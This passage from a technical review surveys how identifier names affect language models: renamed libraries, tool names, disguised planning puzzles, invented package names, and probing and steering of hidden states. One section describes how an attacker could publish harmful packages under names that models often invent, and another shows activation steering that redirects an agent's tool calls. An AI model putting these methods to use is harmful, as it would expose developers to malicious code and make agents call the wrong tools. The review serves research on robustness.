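and the program stopped because two inputs were missing. NumPy has a function called `where` that does accept a condition alone, so the model may have followed what it remembered about that one. Zhang and colleagues treat the error as a failure to use the specification, without tracing it to NumPy.

In their other example, the model multiplied an array without first converting it to the library's own type. This mistake is more understandable because the function header already declared the input to be an `Array`.

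*Learning from Execution* (2026) reports that models given all the documentation they needed for a private library still called functions that didn't exist.

A library can also become unfamiliar through an update. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes made to popular Python libraries after December 2023. Of the functions affected, 45 were removed or marked for removal, 128 were modified and 97 were new. Eleven models, including GPT-4o-mini, had to write a short program using each function.

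With only a short description of the change, 74.64% of the programs contained some attempt to use the updated function, and 42.55% of those ran. Roughly a third of all the programs therefore contained an attempt and ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%.

Old names don't seem to have been the main problem. Among the programs that ignored the update, 42.1% left out the required function and 16.4% used the old one. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of the failures among programs that tried to use the update but didn't run.

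In *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026), much stronger models had less trouble with changed functions, although they received no full documentation. The benchmark has about 125,000 questions on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, and compares unchanged functions with added, removed or altered ones. The models answered without tools or written reasoning, and the table shows their average scores over four tasks.

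| | Unchanged functions | Changed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

In one task, the models had to fill in a missing function call in real code. A description of the function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding the library's version number did not improve accuracy further. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the models have little knowledge of which version a function belongs to. The gain from the description is harder to interpret, because a gap in a program can often be filled in several sensible ways, and the description shows which one is expected.

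When the models chose a wrong function, it was usually a real one from the right version of the library. They also invented some function names, though later GPT models did this much less than earlier ones. Very few wrong answers were functions that existed only in another version. Cipollone and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to use common functions that work in most versions.

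When the models had to list all of a function's parameters from memory, however, generally 6–14% of their answers belonged to another version and 7–42% had never existed in any version. Some of the latter may still have worked, because certain functions accept parameters that their signatures don't list.

An agent could look up the right name, but something has to prompt it to check. An older function that still works produces no error message, so the agent may never do so.

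### Uninformative names in tools and databases

Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025), in *Live API-Bench*, tested agents on tools that kept their documentation but had their names replaced with placeholders such as `FUNC_1` and `ARG_1`. The researchers built the tools in three ways before replacing the names. The agents used them to answer questions about 11 databases, and saw the result of each call before making the next.

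| Tools | Best agent with original names | Effect of placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Seven general tools, such as `sort_data` | 15% of questions | nearly all failed |
| General tools plus one for each column | 17% | nearly all failed |
| One specific tool for each question | 50% | a loss of about 3% |

Replacing the specific tools' names with placeholders removed very little information, because their descriptions said nearly the same thing. For example, `get_free_meal_count_ratio` was described as "Get free meal count ratio for a given county". Tajdini and colleagues found a similarly small loss when they gave well-described tools neutral labels.

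Elder and colleagues think the general tools failed because their descriptions were harder to interpret. Another possible cause is that some descriptions referred to parameters by name. For example, `sort_data` is described as sorting by `key_name`, which would make little sense if the parameter had become `ARG_2` and the description still used the old name. The agents' scores also had little room to fall, since even the best agents had answered only 15–17% of these questions before the names were changed.

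Familiarity with the whole interface probably matters more than the individual names. GPT-4o answered 39% of the questions in the first set when it wrote database queries in SQL, but 3% when it used the seven general tools with no feedback between calls. SQL is common in training data, unlike the tools, but the tools' strict output format also caused many of the failures.

Table and column names matter in SQL too, because a model has to match the words of a question to the right column. *Finding the Right Tables and Columns* (2026) reports that 71% of the column names needed to answer the questions in one benchmark were abbreviations or codes, such as `mtbfh` and `coordopsref`. These names were the main reason search models had trouble finding the right columns.

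*SNAILS*, a 2025 study, examined how natural table and column names are and how that affects the queries models write. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) cites it as evidence that the quality of names directly affects accuracy. In the 2026 paper's own example, about chemicals that cause cancer, a model wrote the wrong query when the information was in a column called `label` in a table called `molecule`, but the right one when the column was called `carcinogenic_flag` and the table `Chem_Molecules`.

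Readers could not tell from the name `label` what the column recorded. The new name added a fact about the data, so the example shows the value of documentation as much as the value of a good name. A test could separate the two by keeping the name `label` and explaining the column in a description.

### A planning puzzle in disguise

In the puzzle Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form a required arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the puzzle with strange words but still gives the model every fact it needs. Valmeekam and colleagues introduced this version for language models in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), following an idea by the planning researcher Drew McDermott. They wanted to test whether models plan by applying the rules or rely on what words like "pick up" normally mean.

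Here is one action in both versions:

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up block A | attack object A |
| Must be true before | A is clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty | province A, planet A, harmony |
| Becomes true | the hand is holding A | pain A |
| Stops being true | A is clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty | province A, planet A, harmony |

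"Object A craves object B" means that A is on top of B. The rules are otherwise the same, so any plan for one version also solves the other once its words are translated. In another variant, random strings replace the words. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in both renamed versions, taking 0.12 seconds on average.

Early language models failed almost all of these puzzles. The table combines results from a later version of *PlanBench* (2022), the benchmark that includes them, with results for OpenAI's first reasoning models from *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024).

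| Solved (%) | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| o1-mini | – | 3.5 |
| o1-preview | 41.6 | 37.3 |

Misleading words hurt performance no more than random strings did. The first column is slightly higher than the second in every complete row, whereas it should be lower if the models had followed the everyday meanings of "attack" and "feast". The comparison is not quite fair for o1-preview, which saw a worked example only in the version with words. The models seem to struggle mainly because the familiar words are gone, rather than because the new ones mislead them.

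*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that a safety filter stopped Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer to a disguised puzzle, presumably because it mentioned attacks and pain.

Training on the original puzzle doesn't necessarily help with the disguised one. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) tested a model trained to write plans for puzzles, including Blocksworld but not its disguised version. None of its plans for the disguised version worked. The model tended to write the original actions, such as picking up and stacking blocks, even when the prompt supplied the first disguised step. Mohammadi and colleagues saw a similar return to old names with their renamed library.

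Ordinary models improved on the original puzzle much faster than on the disguised one. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 92% of the original problems with step-by-step reasoning but only 18% of the disguised ones. QwQ-32B, a much smaller model trained to reason at length, did very well on both. Its correct answers to disguised problems usually took 15,000 to 20,000 tokens, far more than for the original ones.

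At least one recent model has almost solved Mystery Blocksworld. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models on four sets of planning problems, two of them disguised. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% on average without help, and its scores on the four sets were so close that it must have solved well over 90% of Mystery Blocksworld. The paper's planning system greatly improved GPT-5.4's scores, raising them to 100% on three of the four sets.

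Harder planning problems are still more difficult for language models when the names in them are disguised. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) obscured the names in tasks from several domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

| Tasks solved | Original names | Obscured names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
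| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |

The models that solved the most tasks also lost the smallest share of them. This matches the results for short programs, where renaming had less effect on most of the stronger models. Gemini 3 Pro still lost 30 tasks, even though no fact about the rules was missing.

Longer reasoning probably helps because the model can work through the rules one by one, or translate the puzzle into something it knows. It doesn't need to do this when the words are familiar. Familiar words may also make a long plan easier to keep track of, just as a person would more easily remember that a block is on the table than that an object is "planet".

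### Packages that don't exist

Programs often depend on packages, bundles of code that developers download from a public registry such as PyPI for Python. Models writing code sometimes name a package that nobody has published, which researchers call package hallucination. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) separates natural cases, where the model comes up with the name, from induced ones, where the user asks for a package that doesn't exist and the model goes along with it. Natural cases are better evidence of how models produce names.

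A model generates a package name token by token. If a user wants a program that converts recipes to metric units, `recipe` is a likely start and `-converter` a likely continuation, because package names often combine a subject with a function. Both steps are reasonable even if nobody has published a package called `recipe-converter`, and the model can't check the registry unless it has a tool for that.

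Feitelson and colleagues found that two people rarely choose the same name for the same thing. A model that guessed names as a programmer would might therefore produce a sensible name and still usually miss the real one.

Packages for the programming language Go show this pattern because their names are often web addresses. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that more than half of the github.com addresses its models generated for Go packages were invented. The models often got the website right, since it appears in many real examples, but got the rest of the address wrong. One string they produced was "your package name", evidently copied from a placeholder in some instructions.

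The best-known measurement is by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025). According to *PackMonitor* (2026), they put around 40,000 programming questions to 16 models and collected over a million package recommendations. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), which extends this work to Rust, notes that the rate of invented names depended on the model, its size and the programming language.

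In August 2026, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reported that, on average, 24.7% of the Python packages that eight models recommended didn't exist. Modules that come with Python need no download and may be missing from the package registry. Counting them as invented would have raised the figure to 32.3%.

Random sampling explains only a small part of this. When the models always chose the most probable token, 19.3% of the packages were still invented, so a name that doesn't exist can be the model's best guess. Giving the models retrieved information about packages reduced the rate to 11.5%.

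These averages are a poor guide to the best current models. At least two of the eight models had only 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named. The decline in made-up function names across GPT models in *LibEvoBench* suggests that stronger models would also invent fewer packages, though the functions in three famous libraries are easier to memorize than the names of all the packages on PyPI.

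An invented package name becomes dangerous if an attacker registers it. *PackMonitor* describes how an attacker could, without manipulating the model, collect the names that popular models invent most often and publish harmful packages under them. If a model then invented one of those names again, a developer who ran its code would install the attacker's package instead of getting an error.

Such a registration would also distort later measurements, because a simple check of the registry would count the name as real. *Importing Phantoms* avoids this by also counting a package name as invented if someone first registered it after the model's training data ends.

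### What each design changes

The tests differ in how well they separate lost information, lost familiarity and false suggestions.

| Test | Does the model get the facts it needs? | What changes besides the name |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed pandas, no documentation | No | Access to remembered facts |
| Renamed pandas, with documentation | Partly | Familiarity and the wording of descriptions |
| ndonnx and numba-cuda | Mostly | The library itself |
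| Updated functions | Depends on the documentation | Often parameters or behaviour |
| Placeholder names for tools | Yes for specific tools, less clearly for general ones | Possibly the sense of the descriptions |
| Clearer column names | Only after renaming | Information about the data |
| Mystery Blocksworld | Yes | Familiarity and natural wording |
| Package recommendations | No | Nothing, as there is no second version to compare |

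Mystery Blocksworld isolates the effect of names best, because its rules are complete and the original and renamed versions are equally easy for a conventional planner. But some prompts remove more than the name. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024), the list of actions explains `PICK-UP` as picking up a block from the table but explains `ATTACK` only as "attack object". The full rules appear elsewhere in the prompt, but the renamed version lacks a short summary of what the action does.

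Other tests change too much to measure the effect of names. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) had six coding agents work in obscure languages such as Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Agents with similar scores on ordinary coding benchmarks had very different scores in these languages. Both the grammar and the vocabulary of these languages are unfamiliar, so the results show how well an agent adapts to an unfamiliar system in general.

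*Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (2026) goes further and withholds both the name and the description. Models can work out what its 741 Python functions do only by looking at what they return for different inputs, and frontier models did poorly. This suggests that agents may struggle when they have to learn a tool by trying it out. But the test has no version with the names restored, so it doesn't show how much a good name would have helped.

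None of these designs fully separates the effect of an informative name from that of a familiar one. A test using a new library with two sets of names, one descriptive and one of placeholders, would come closer. Both versions would need the same complete documentation, and neither should resemble a library in the model's training data. If the descriptive names still gave better results, recall of the new library could not be the reason.

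## Measurements inside the model

All the tests described so far compare what models write when identifiers are renamed. A changed answer alone doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the code or understood it but failed to use what it knew. Researchers can investigate this by examining the numbers a model computes before it writes. This requires direct access to the model, so work on names has mostly used small open models, with at most 27 billion parameters. The best current models may behave differently.

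### Hidden states, probes and steering

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, and updates this list, called the hidden state, in a series of layers. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into a score for every possible next token.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a variable's type, from a model's hidden states. If it works on new examples, the hidden states contain that information, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether it does by changing part of the hidden state while the model runs. If the output changes as predicted, that part can affect what the model does.

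### Variables under neutral and false names

In the `total_price` function, the variable `total` has the role of accumulating values. A variable that kept the highest price so far would have a different role. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, trained probes to recognize eleven such roles in five open models. They measured how often a probe scored a variable with the role higher than one without it. Random guessing would do this half the time.

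On a set of test pairs, the probes still identified a variable's role about 88% of the time after the researchers gave the variables neutral names, a drop of at most 1.7 percentage points. The accuracy of a classifier that saw only the names fell from 60% to 49%. The hidden states therefore contained information about a variable's role that didn't come from its own name, though other names and comments in the code may have contributed. The test didn't cover misleading names, such as `highest` for a variable that adds up prices.

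In *TypeProbe*, Gorgone and Carcassi (2026) tested false names on two older code models. They generated programs in which variable names indicated the wrong type, such as `var_int` for a string. In Python without type annotations, a probe's accuracy at identifying the type of a function's input fell by about 23 points in CodeLlama 7B and 9 points in SantaCoder 1.1B. With correct type annotations, it still fell by 21 and 17 points, respectively.

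The probe often confused similar types, such as whole numbers with decimals or one kind of list with another. If it had simply read the type from the name, its errors would have been spread evenly, because the false types were random. False names therefore seem to have made the type harder to read without replacing it. The researchers didn't test names like `var_int` on variables that really were integers, so some of the drop may also come from the unfamiliar style of the names.

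A model may also keep the information it needs for the correct answer even when a new name leads it to a wrong one. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) started with programs for which StarCoderBase, another code model, predicted a type correctly. They then renamed variables and types or removed annotations until the model predicted the wrong type. In one case, changing `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to make it predict `Repository` instead of `dict`.

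Lucchetti and Guha averaged the difference between the model's hidden states before and after the edits, then added this average to its hidden states on other edited programs that it got wrong. In the 1-billion-parameter version, this corrected 90% of the errors caused by renaming types in Python and 75% in TypeScript. They added the same average for every program, so it could hardly have supplied each missing type. They think the edits kept the model from recognizing that it should predict a type, and that adding the average restored this recognition.

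### One vector per tool

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, used a similar method to change which tool a model calls. They gave models a list of 15 tools and a request, and wrote the start of the answer themselves so that the model's next word would be a tool name. For each tool, they took two or three requests that called for it and averaged the hidden states at the last token of the prompt:

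v = (1/n) · Σ hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the hidden state for request j, n is the number of requests, and v is the tool vector. To move a new request from tool a to tool b, they added part of the difference between the two vectors to its hidden state h:

h′ = h + α · (v_b − v_a)

The factor α sets how much of the difference between two tools' vectors is added to the hidden state, and it was 0.7 in the main experiment. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, with a vector of (4, 1) for the weather tool and (1, 3) for the music tool. Subtracting the weather vector from the music vector gives (−3, 2). Adding 0.7 times that difference to a weather request at (4, 1) gives (1.9, 2.4), which is closer to the music vector than to the weather vector. The request and the list of tools stay the same.

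Wu and colleagues tested all 210 ordered pairs of tools, using requests that hadn't contributed to the vectors. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering produced a call to the chosen tool in 56–78% of pairs. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1%. The pairs reuse the same 15 requests and tools, so each model's rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

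Steering in the last layer might work simply by raising the score of the tool's name. To check, the researchers compared it with a change of the same size designed only to raise the score of the name's first token. The table shows how many of the 210 pairs each method switched.

| | Layer | Tool vectors | Name score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | middle | 92 | 2 |
| | last | 119 | 136 |
| Qwen 3 4B | middle | 125 | 45 |
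| | last | 150 | 165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | middle | 53 | 6 |
| | last | 125 | 159 |

Raising the name's score worked better in the last layer, but the tool vectors worked much better in the middle layers, so these vectors must contain information about the choice beyond the word the model is about to write. The table shows the middle layers where the gap was largest, but the tool vectors also worked better in those layers when Wu and colleagues repeated the test with other requests.

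Reading the right tool from the hidden state is weaker evidence, because the right tool is often obvious from the request. On BFCL, a separate program given only the request identified the right tool 81% of the time, while comparing hidden states with tool vectors identified it 53–74% of the time for three instruction-tuned models. The hidden state also reflects the tool list. When the researchers removed the tool that a request needed, three models chose a replacement in 35 cases. The last-layer hidden state matched that replacement in 22 of those cases after the removal, compared with 7 before.

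These measurements may eventually help catch mistakes before an agent acts. Calls were more likely to be wrong when the hidden state was about equally close to two tool vectors. But when Wu and colleagues let the closest vector override the model's choice in 20 airline-service tasks, the success rates of five models changed by −30 to +5 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

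### Tools that share a first word

Four of the 15 tool names begin with `get`: `get_weather`, `get_news`, `get_stock_price` and `get_directions`. Last-layer steering affects only the first token of the answer. Steering a weather request towards `get_news` therefore raises the score of `get`, which the model was going to write anyway. The model then continues from the unchanged prompt and completes the name as `get_weather`.

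A request for one of the other eleven tools can be steered to `get`, but the model will then always complete the same one of the four names. This limits the number of possible switches:

- From the 4 `get` tools to the 11 others: 4 × 11 = 44
- From the 11 others to each other: 11 × 10 = 110
- From the 11 others to one `get` tool each: 11

That makes 165 of the 210 pairs, or 79%, so the best models, at 78%, are close to the maximum. When Wu and colleagues gave every tool a name with a different first token, the success rate rose from 56% to 89% for Gemma 3 4B, from 71% to 90% for Qwen 3 4B, and from 60% to 77% for Llama 3.1 8B.

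Real tools often share prefixes too. In one test with real online services, each subject area had three tools whose names began with the same word. Steering usually moved the call to the right area, but the eight models named the right tool in only 23–37% of pairs.

### Anonymous and shuffled tool names

Wu and colleagues also replaced the 15 tool names with `tool_00` to `tool_14`, left the descriptions and parameters unchanged, and computed new tool vectors. Without steering, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 100% to 80%, but Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B still chose the right tool every time. This agrees with the behavioural tests in which good descriptions largely made up for uninformative names.

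Steering, however, almost stopped working with anonymous names. It switched at most 2 pairs, compared with 187 to 209 of the 210 pairs in seven models with readable names. The readable names must have had different first tokens, because four `get` tools would have limited the switches to 165.

Every anonymous name begins with `tool_`, and this shared first token is enough to explain the steering failure. Last-layer steering can only make the model more likely to write a token it would have written anyway, because the digits that distinguish the tools come later. The failure therefore doesn't show that the tool vectors depended on meaningful names. A fairer test would use equally meaningless names with different first tokens, such as single letters.

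The researchers also shuffled the readable names among the tools. For example, the weather tool might now be called `play_music`. A vector built from weather requests could then make the model write either `play_music`, the name on the list, or `get_weather`, the expected name. In five of seven models, steering produced the name on the list. This is correct because a call to the expected name would reach a different tool. It suggests that these models had connected the request with the tool's description and then looked up its name. Wu and colleagues don't report how consistent the effect was within each model, or what the other two models did.

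A probe gives better evidence that a model can represent a tool independently of its name. In records of agents handling airline customers, the researchers renamed 14 tools `act_A` to `act_N`, then reassigned the letters so that every tool had a different one. A probe trained to predict the next tool under one set of letters worked just as well under the other. For Qwen 3 14B, the probe's accuracy was 86–89% in every combination of training and test letters. For Gemma 3 4B, it was 51–55% when the probe was trained and tested on the same letters and 57% when the letters differed.

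The probe can't have relied on the letters, since they had changed, but it may have relied on the conversation or the descriptions, which stayed the same. The tests were small, with 24 to 59 examples per model, and they don't show whether the models use the information the probe found.

### How a tool's name affects its arguments

When steering changed which tool the model called, the model often changed the arguments to fit. For a request to translate "hello" into French, Gemma 3 4B normally gave the text and the language as arguments. When steering made it call the music tool instead, it requested a song called "hello". When steering made it call the directions tool for an alarm request, it requested a route from the current location to the nearest hospital, although the user hadn't mentioned a hospital.

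The model can fit its arguments to the new tool without steering. Wu and colleagues tested this by writing the new tool's name into the answer and letting the model continue. In a third version, they also replaced the parameter names in the tool list with `p1`, `p2` and so on. The table shows how often the arguments fitted the new tool's schema in 30 pairs.

| Fitting arguments (%) | Steering | Name supplied | Name supplied, parameters `p1`, `p2` |
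|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 23 | 27 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 | 53 | 30 |

Llama scored lower with steering because steering failed to change the name in some pairs. In the other pairs, the two methods had nearly the same effect, so the name alone can account for the new arguments. A wrong tool name can therefore lead to a call that looks well formed but has little to do with the request.

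The last column suggests that the models also rely on familiar parameter names. They often failed to use the labels given in the list, much as models did with the renamed Pydantic library.

### The verb in the request

An agent also has to decide whether to call a tool, and a single word in the request can change that decision. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, built pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb, such as "write" and "discuss". For each of seven open models, they kept 500 pairs where the model began a tool call with the first verb and answered in text with the second. Because they selected the pairs for this effect, the pairs don't measure how often it occurs.

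The average difference between the hidden states in these pairs served as a vector for calling a tool. In Qwen3-8B, adding the vector on "discuss" requests made the model begin a call every time, and subtracting it on "write" requests always prevented one. The vector also worked, less reliably, in long customer-service conversations with many tools. In those conversations, adding it started a call in 70% of the cases where the model would otherwise have answered in text, and subtracting it stopped 37% of the calls the model would otherwise have made.

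The effect of a verb depends on which tool is available. Gong and colleagues combined two verbs with two tools and measured how often Qwen3-8B began a call in 100 requests of each kind.

| | `write_file` available | `submit_review` available |
|---|---|---|
| "Write …" | 100% | 34% |
| "Review …" | 4% | 100% |

The model may have chosen the tool because its name matched the verb or because its function suited the task. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because a tool for submitting reviews and a tool for writing files differ in function as well as name. Giving the same two tools neutral names and clear descriptions would show how much of the effect comes from the matching words.

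## Trials of ways to reduce dependence on names

The easiest remedy is to warn the model that names may be false, but warnings haven't worked well. In the Opus 4.6 case study, false names persisted despite every instruction to verify them. Face/Off reports only slightly better results.

### Warnings in the prompt

Shen and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt for summarizing code. In one, they added examples of renamed code with correct summaries. In the other, they told the model that someone might have altered the names and asked it to replace them with anonymous ones before summarizing the code. They also tested both changes together.

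The prompts left scores for summaries of code with original names about the same and raised several scores for code with donor names. But even with the best prompt, GPT-3.5-turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored lower on code with donor names than they had earlier on anonymous code. GPT-3.5-turbo had scored 18.75 with original names, 14.97 with anonymous names and 12.76 with donor names, so the best prompt closed less than 37% of the gap between original and donor names. It closed less than 26% of the gap for DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

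A model that replaced the names correctly would then be summarizing anonymous code, so one might expect it to reach at least the anonymous score. Perhaps it replaced some names incorrectly, or the donor names still influenced it because they remained in the context. Using an ordinary program to replace the names before the model sees the code avoids both problems.

### Training on anonymous code

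Shen and colleagues also trained three small models to summarize code, using original code, anonymous code or an equal mixture. The table shows how closely the models' summaries matched human ones, measured by the same crude word-overlap score as before.

| Model and training code | Original names | Anonymous names | Donor names | Gap, original to donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, original | 19.50 | 13.75 | 9.84 | 9.66 |
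| CodeBERT, anonymous | 18.49 | 15.83 | 13.83 | 4.66 |
| CodeBERT, mixed | 19.31 | 15.91 | 10.37 | 8.94 |
| CodeT5, original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 | 10.95 |
| CodeT5, anonymous | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 | 5.90 |
| CodeT5, mixed | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 | 10.34 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, original | 22.22 | 13.63 | 12.31 | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, anonymous | 20.73 | 17.87 | 15.95 | 4.78 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, mixed | 21.34 | 17.81 | 13.17 | 8.17 |

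Training on anonymous code roughly halved the gap in summary quality between code with its original names and anonymous code. However, between 20% and 35% of that reduction came from worse summaries of code with its original names.

Mixed training mostly avoided this loss and worked just as well on anonymous code, but it closed only 6–18% of the gap, probably because the meaningful names in the mixture were the original ones and usually fitted the code. The models could learn to work without names, but little in the training taught them not to rely on names when they were present. Shen and colleagues didn't train on donor names, because randomly chosen donors give a model no stable pattern to learn.

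*ObscuraCoder* (2025) applies this kind of training earlier. Its models learned from scratch to translate ordinary code into obfuscated versions and back. Also scrambling the import statements in some samples greatly improved the models' ability to write code that uses libraries, even though those samples were no longer correct programs.

### Adding the structure of the program

Another approach gives the model information about a program that doesn't depend on what its names mean. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding*, represent each program as a graph whose nodes are pieces of code and whose links show the syntax, the order of execution and the movement of data. Their system, CGBridge, compresses the graph into 32 vectors and puts them in front of the prompt. Training changes only the added components, not the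 language model.

To test CGBridge, the team replaced function and variable names in Python code with random ones but left calls to outside libraries unchanged. Another language model graded the code summaries from 0 to 4.

| | Original names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, no further training | 2.78 | 2.71 | −2.5% |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 2.83 | 2.40 | −15.2% |
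| With the graph written out as text | 2.96 | 2.13 | −28.4% |
| With CGBridge | 3.23 | 3.22 | −0.3% |

The model lost only 2.5% before fine-tuning, so most of the gap between 15.2% and 0.3% came from fine-tuning on code with its original names. The 1.5-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. CGBridge may have avoided this weakness because the language model's weights didn't change, rather than because of the graph. Testing a version of CGBridge that received the code but no graph would help separate the two explanations.

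The graph written out as text did worst with random names, so not every form of structural information protects a model. CGBridge's graph also contains names, because each node includes text from the program. Chen, Chu and their team didn't test misleading names, which are harder to handle. In Face/Off, donor names halved the search score of GraphCodeBERT, another model that uses program structure.

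### Hiding tool names during training

Tools usually come with descriptions, so researchers can hide the names in training without hiding what the tools do. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, called this function masking. For each masked training example, they:

1. replaced the names of the available functions with random strings
2. did the same with the parameter names
3. changed the default values at random and added them to the parameter descriptions
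4. changed the correct answer to use the new names.

A model can't learn from such an example that `fetch_data` is usually the right choice, so it has to use the descriptions to find the correct function.

Hiding the names in a test as well reduced Hammer's accuracy much less than that of xLAM-1B, an earlier tool-calling model. Hammer also did better on average with ordinary names. When both methods were applied to DeepSeek-Coder models of about 7 billion parameters, Hammer averaged 74.9 for choosing functions and filling in their arguments, compared with 67.7 for xLAM. Hammer was better on three of the five tests and worse on two. It was also trained on 7,500 extra examples in which no available function was suitable, so masking alone may not explain its advantage.

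Lin and colleagues better isolated the effect of masking by varying the share of masked examples. More masking slowed learning on the benchmark that supplied the training data but improved results on a different benchmark. *ToolPRM* (2025), which trains a model to guide another model's function calls, later found a much smaller benefit from masking part of the training data. Average accuracy on BFCL rose from 84.90% to 85.61%.

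Training without masking can make a model more dependent on names. Tajdini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 3,920 tool-calling examples, rewarding correct calls. Its accuracy rose by almost ten points on ordinary BFCL tasks but by less than seven on tasks with altered tool lists or requests.

Their own method keeps neutral labels such as `function_01` in place after training, and a layer of software translates them back into the real names. Each training task also appears with a second list that has new labels, a different order and an inferior copy of every tool, for example one marked as slower. Because the researchers built both lists, they know which tools are equivalent. They add a penalty when the model treats equivalent tools differently:

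D = Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a))

Here q(a) is the probability of choosing action a with the standard list, and p(a) is the probability of choosing the equivalent action with the altered list. The sum includes the option of calling no tool. The penalty is zero if the probabilities match.

The table shows accuracy in percent. The altered tasks include typing errors, misleading extra tools, and cheaper or faster tools under unfamiliar names.

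| | Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-3B, altered | Qwen3.5-4B, ordinary | Qwen3.5-4B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, original names | 63.7 | 33.9 | 84.2 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary training, original names | 73.3 | 40.6 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| Ordinary training, neutral labels in the test | 70.7 | 49.5 | 84.6 | 73.4 |
| Varied lists and neutral labels | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| The same with the penalty | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

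Most of the improvement came from the varied lists and neutral labels. The penalty added only one or two points on the altered tasks, and some of that gain may be luck because the researchers trained each version once. Neutral labels without matching training helped Qwen2.5-3B on altered tasks but hurt Qwen3.5-4B.

The idea of varying the lists comes from earlier work. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trained agents on altered examples but left out changes in how tools respond at runtime. The training still closed 27% of the performance gap those changes caused, so some of the benefit can carry over to a kind of problem that was not in the training.

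The translation layer remains necessary after training. In tasks that asked for the cheaper or faster tool, the trained Qwen2.5-3B succeeded 60.5% of the time with neutral labels and 28.7% with the original names in the same tool order. In the online shop, when synonyms replaced the names of AgentLM-7B's two commands, a similar method raised its reward from 5.5 to 76.0, close to its original level. When the two names were swapped, its reward was still zero.

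### Choosing better names

Instead of teaching a model to manage without good names, a team can give it better ones. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, let the model suggest them. Their method, PA-Tool, shows a model the description of a tool or parameter and asks it for a name 32 times. It then gives each suggestion sᵢ a score:

φ(sᵢ) = the number of other suggestions within 0.2 · ℓ edits of sᵢ

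If the longest suggestion has 15 characters, names up to three edits apart count as similar, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The method picks the suggestion that is similar to the largest number of others, on the theory that a model most often repeats the patterns it has learned best.

The researchers compared these names with the original names and with names that two people with software experience chose. The table shows average accuracy across four kinds of task in MetaTool, a test of how well models choose tools.

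| | Original names | Chosen by people | PA-Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.7 | 67.7 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 75.8 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.1 | 61.8 | 68.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.9 | 74.6 | 76.2 |

Both sets of new names helped, which is direct evidence that good tool names are useful to a model. It is less clear that they helped because they were familiar. For example, PA-Tool renamed `Figlet`, a tool that turns text into ASCII lettering, to `ascii_converter`, which tells anyone more about the tool. Software developers who compared the names without knowing their source preferred PA-Tool's about half the time and the originals about 10% of the time.

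The gains were generally smaller for larger models and in longer tasks. In a simulated retail service, Llama 3.1 8B completed 11.1% of tasks with the new names and 9.7% with the old ones.

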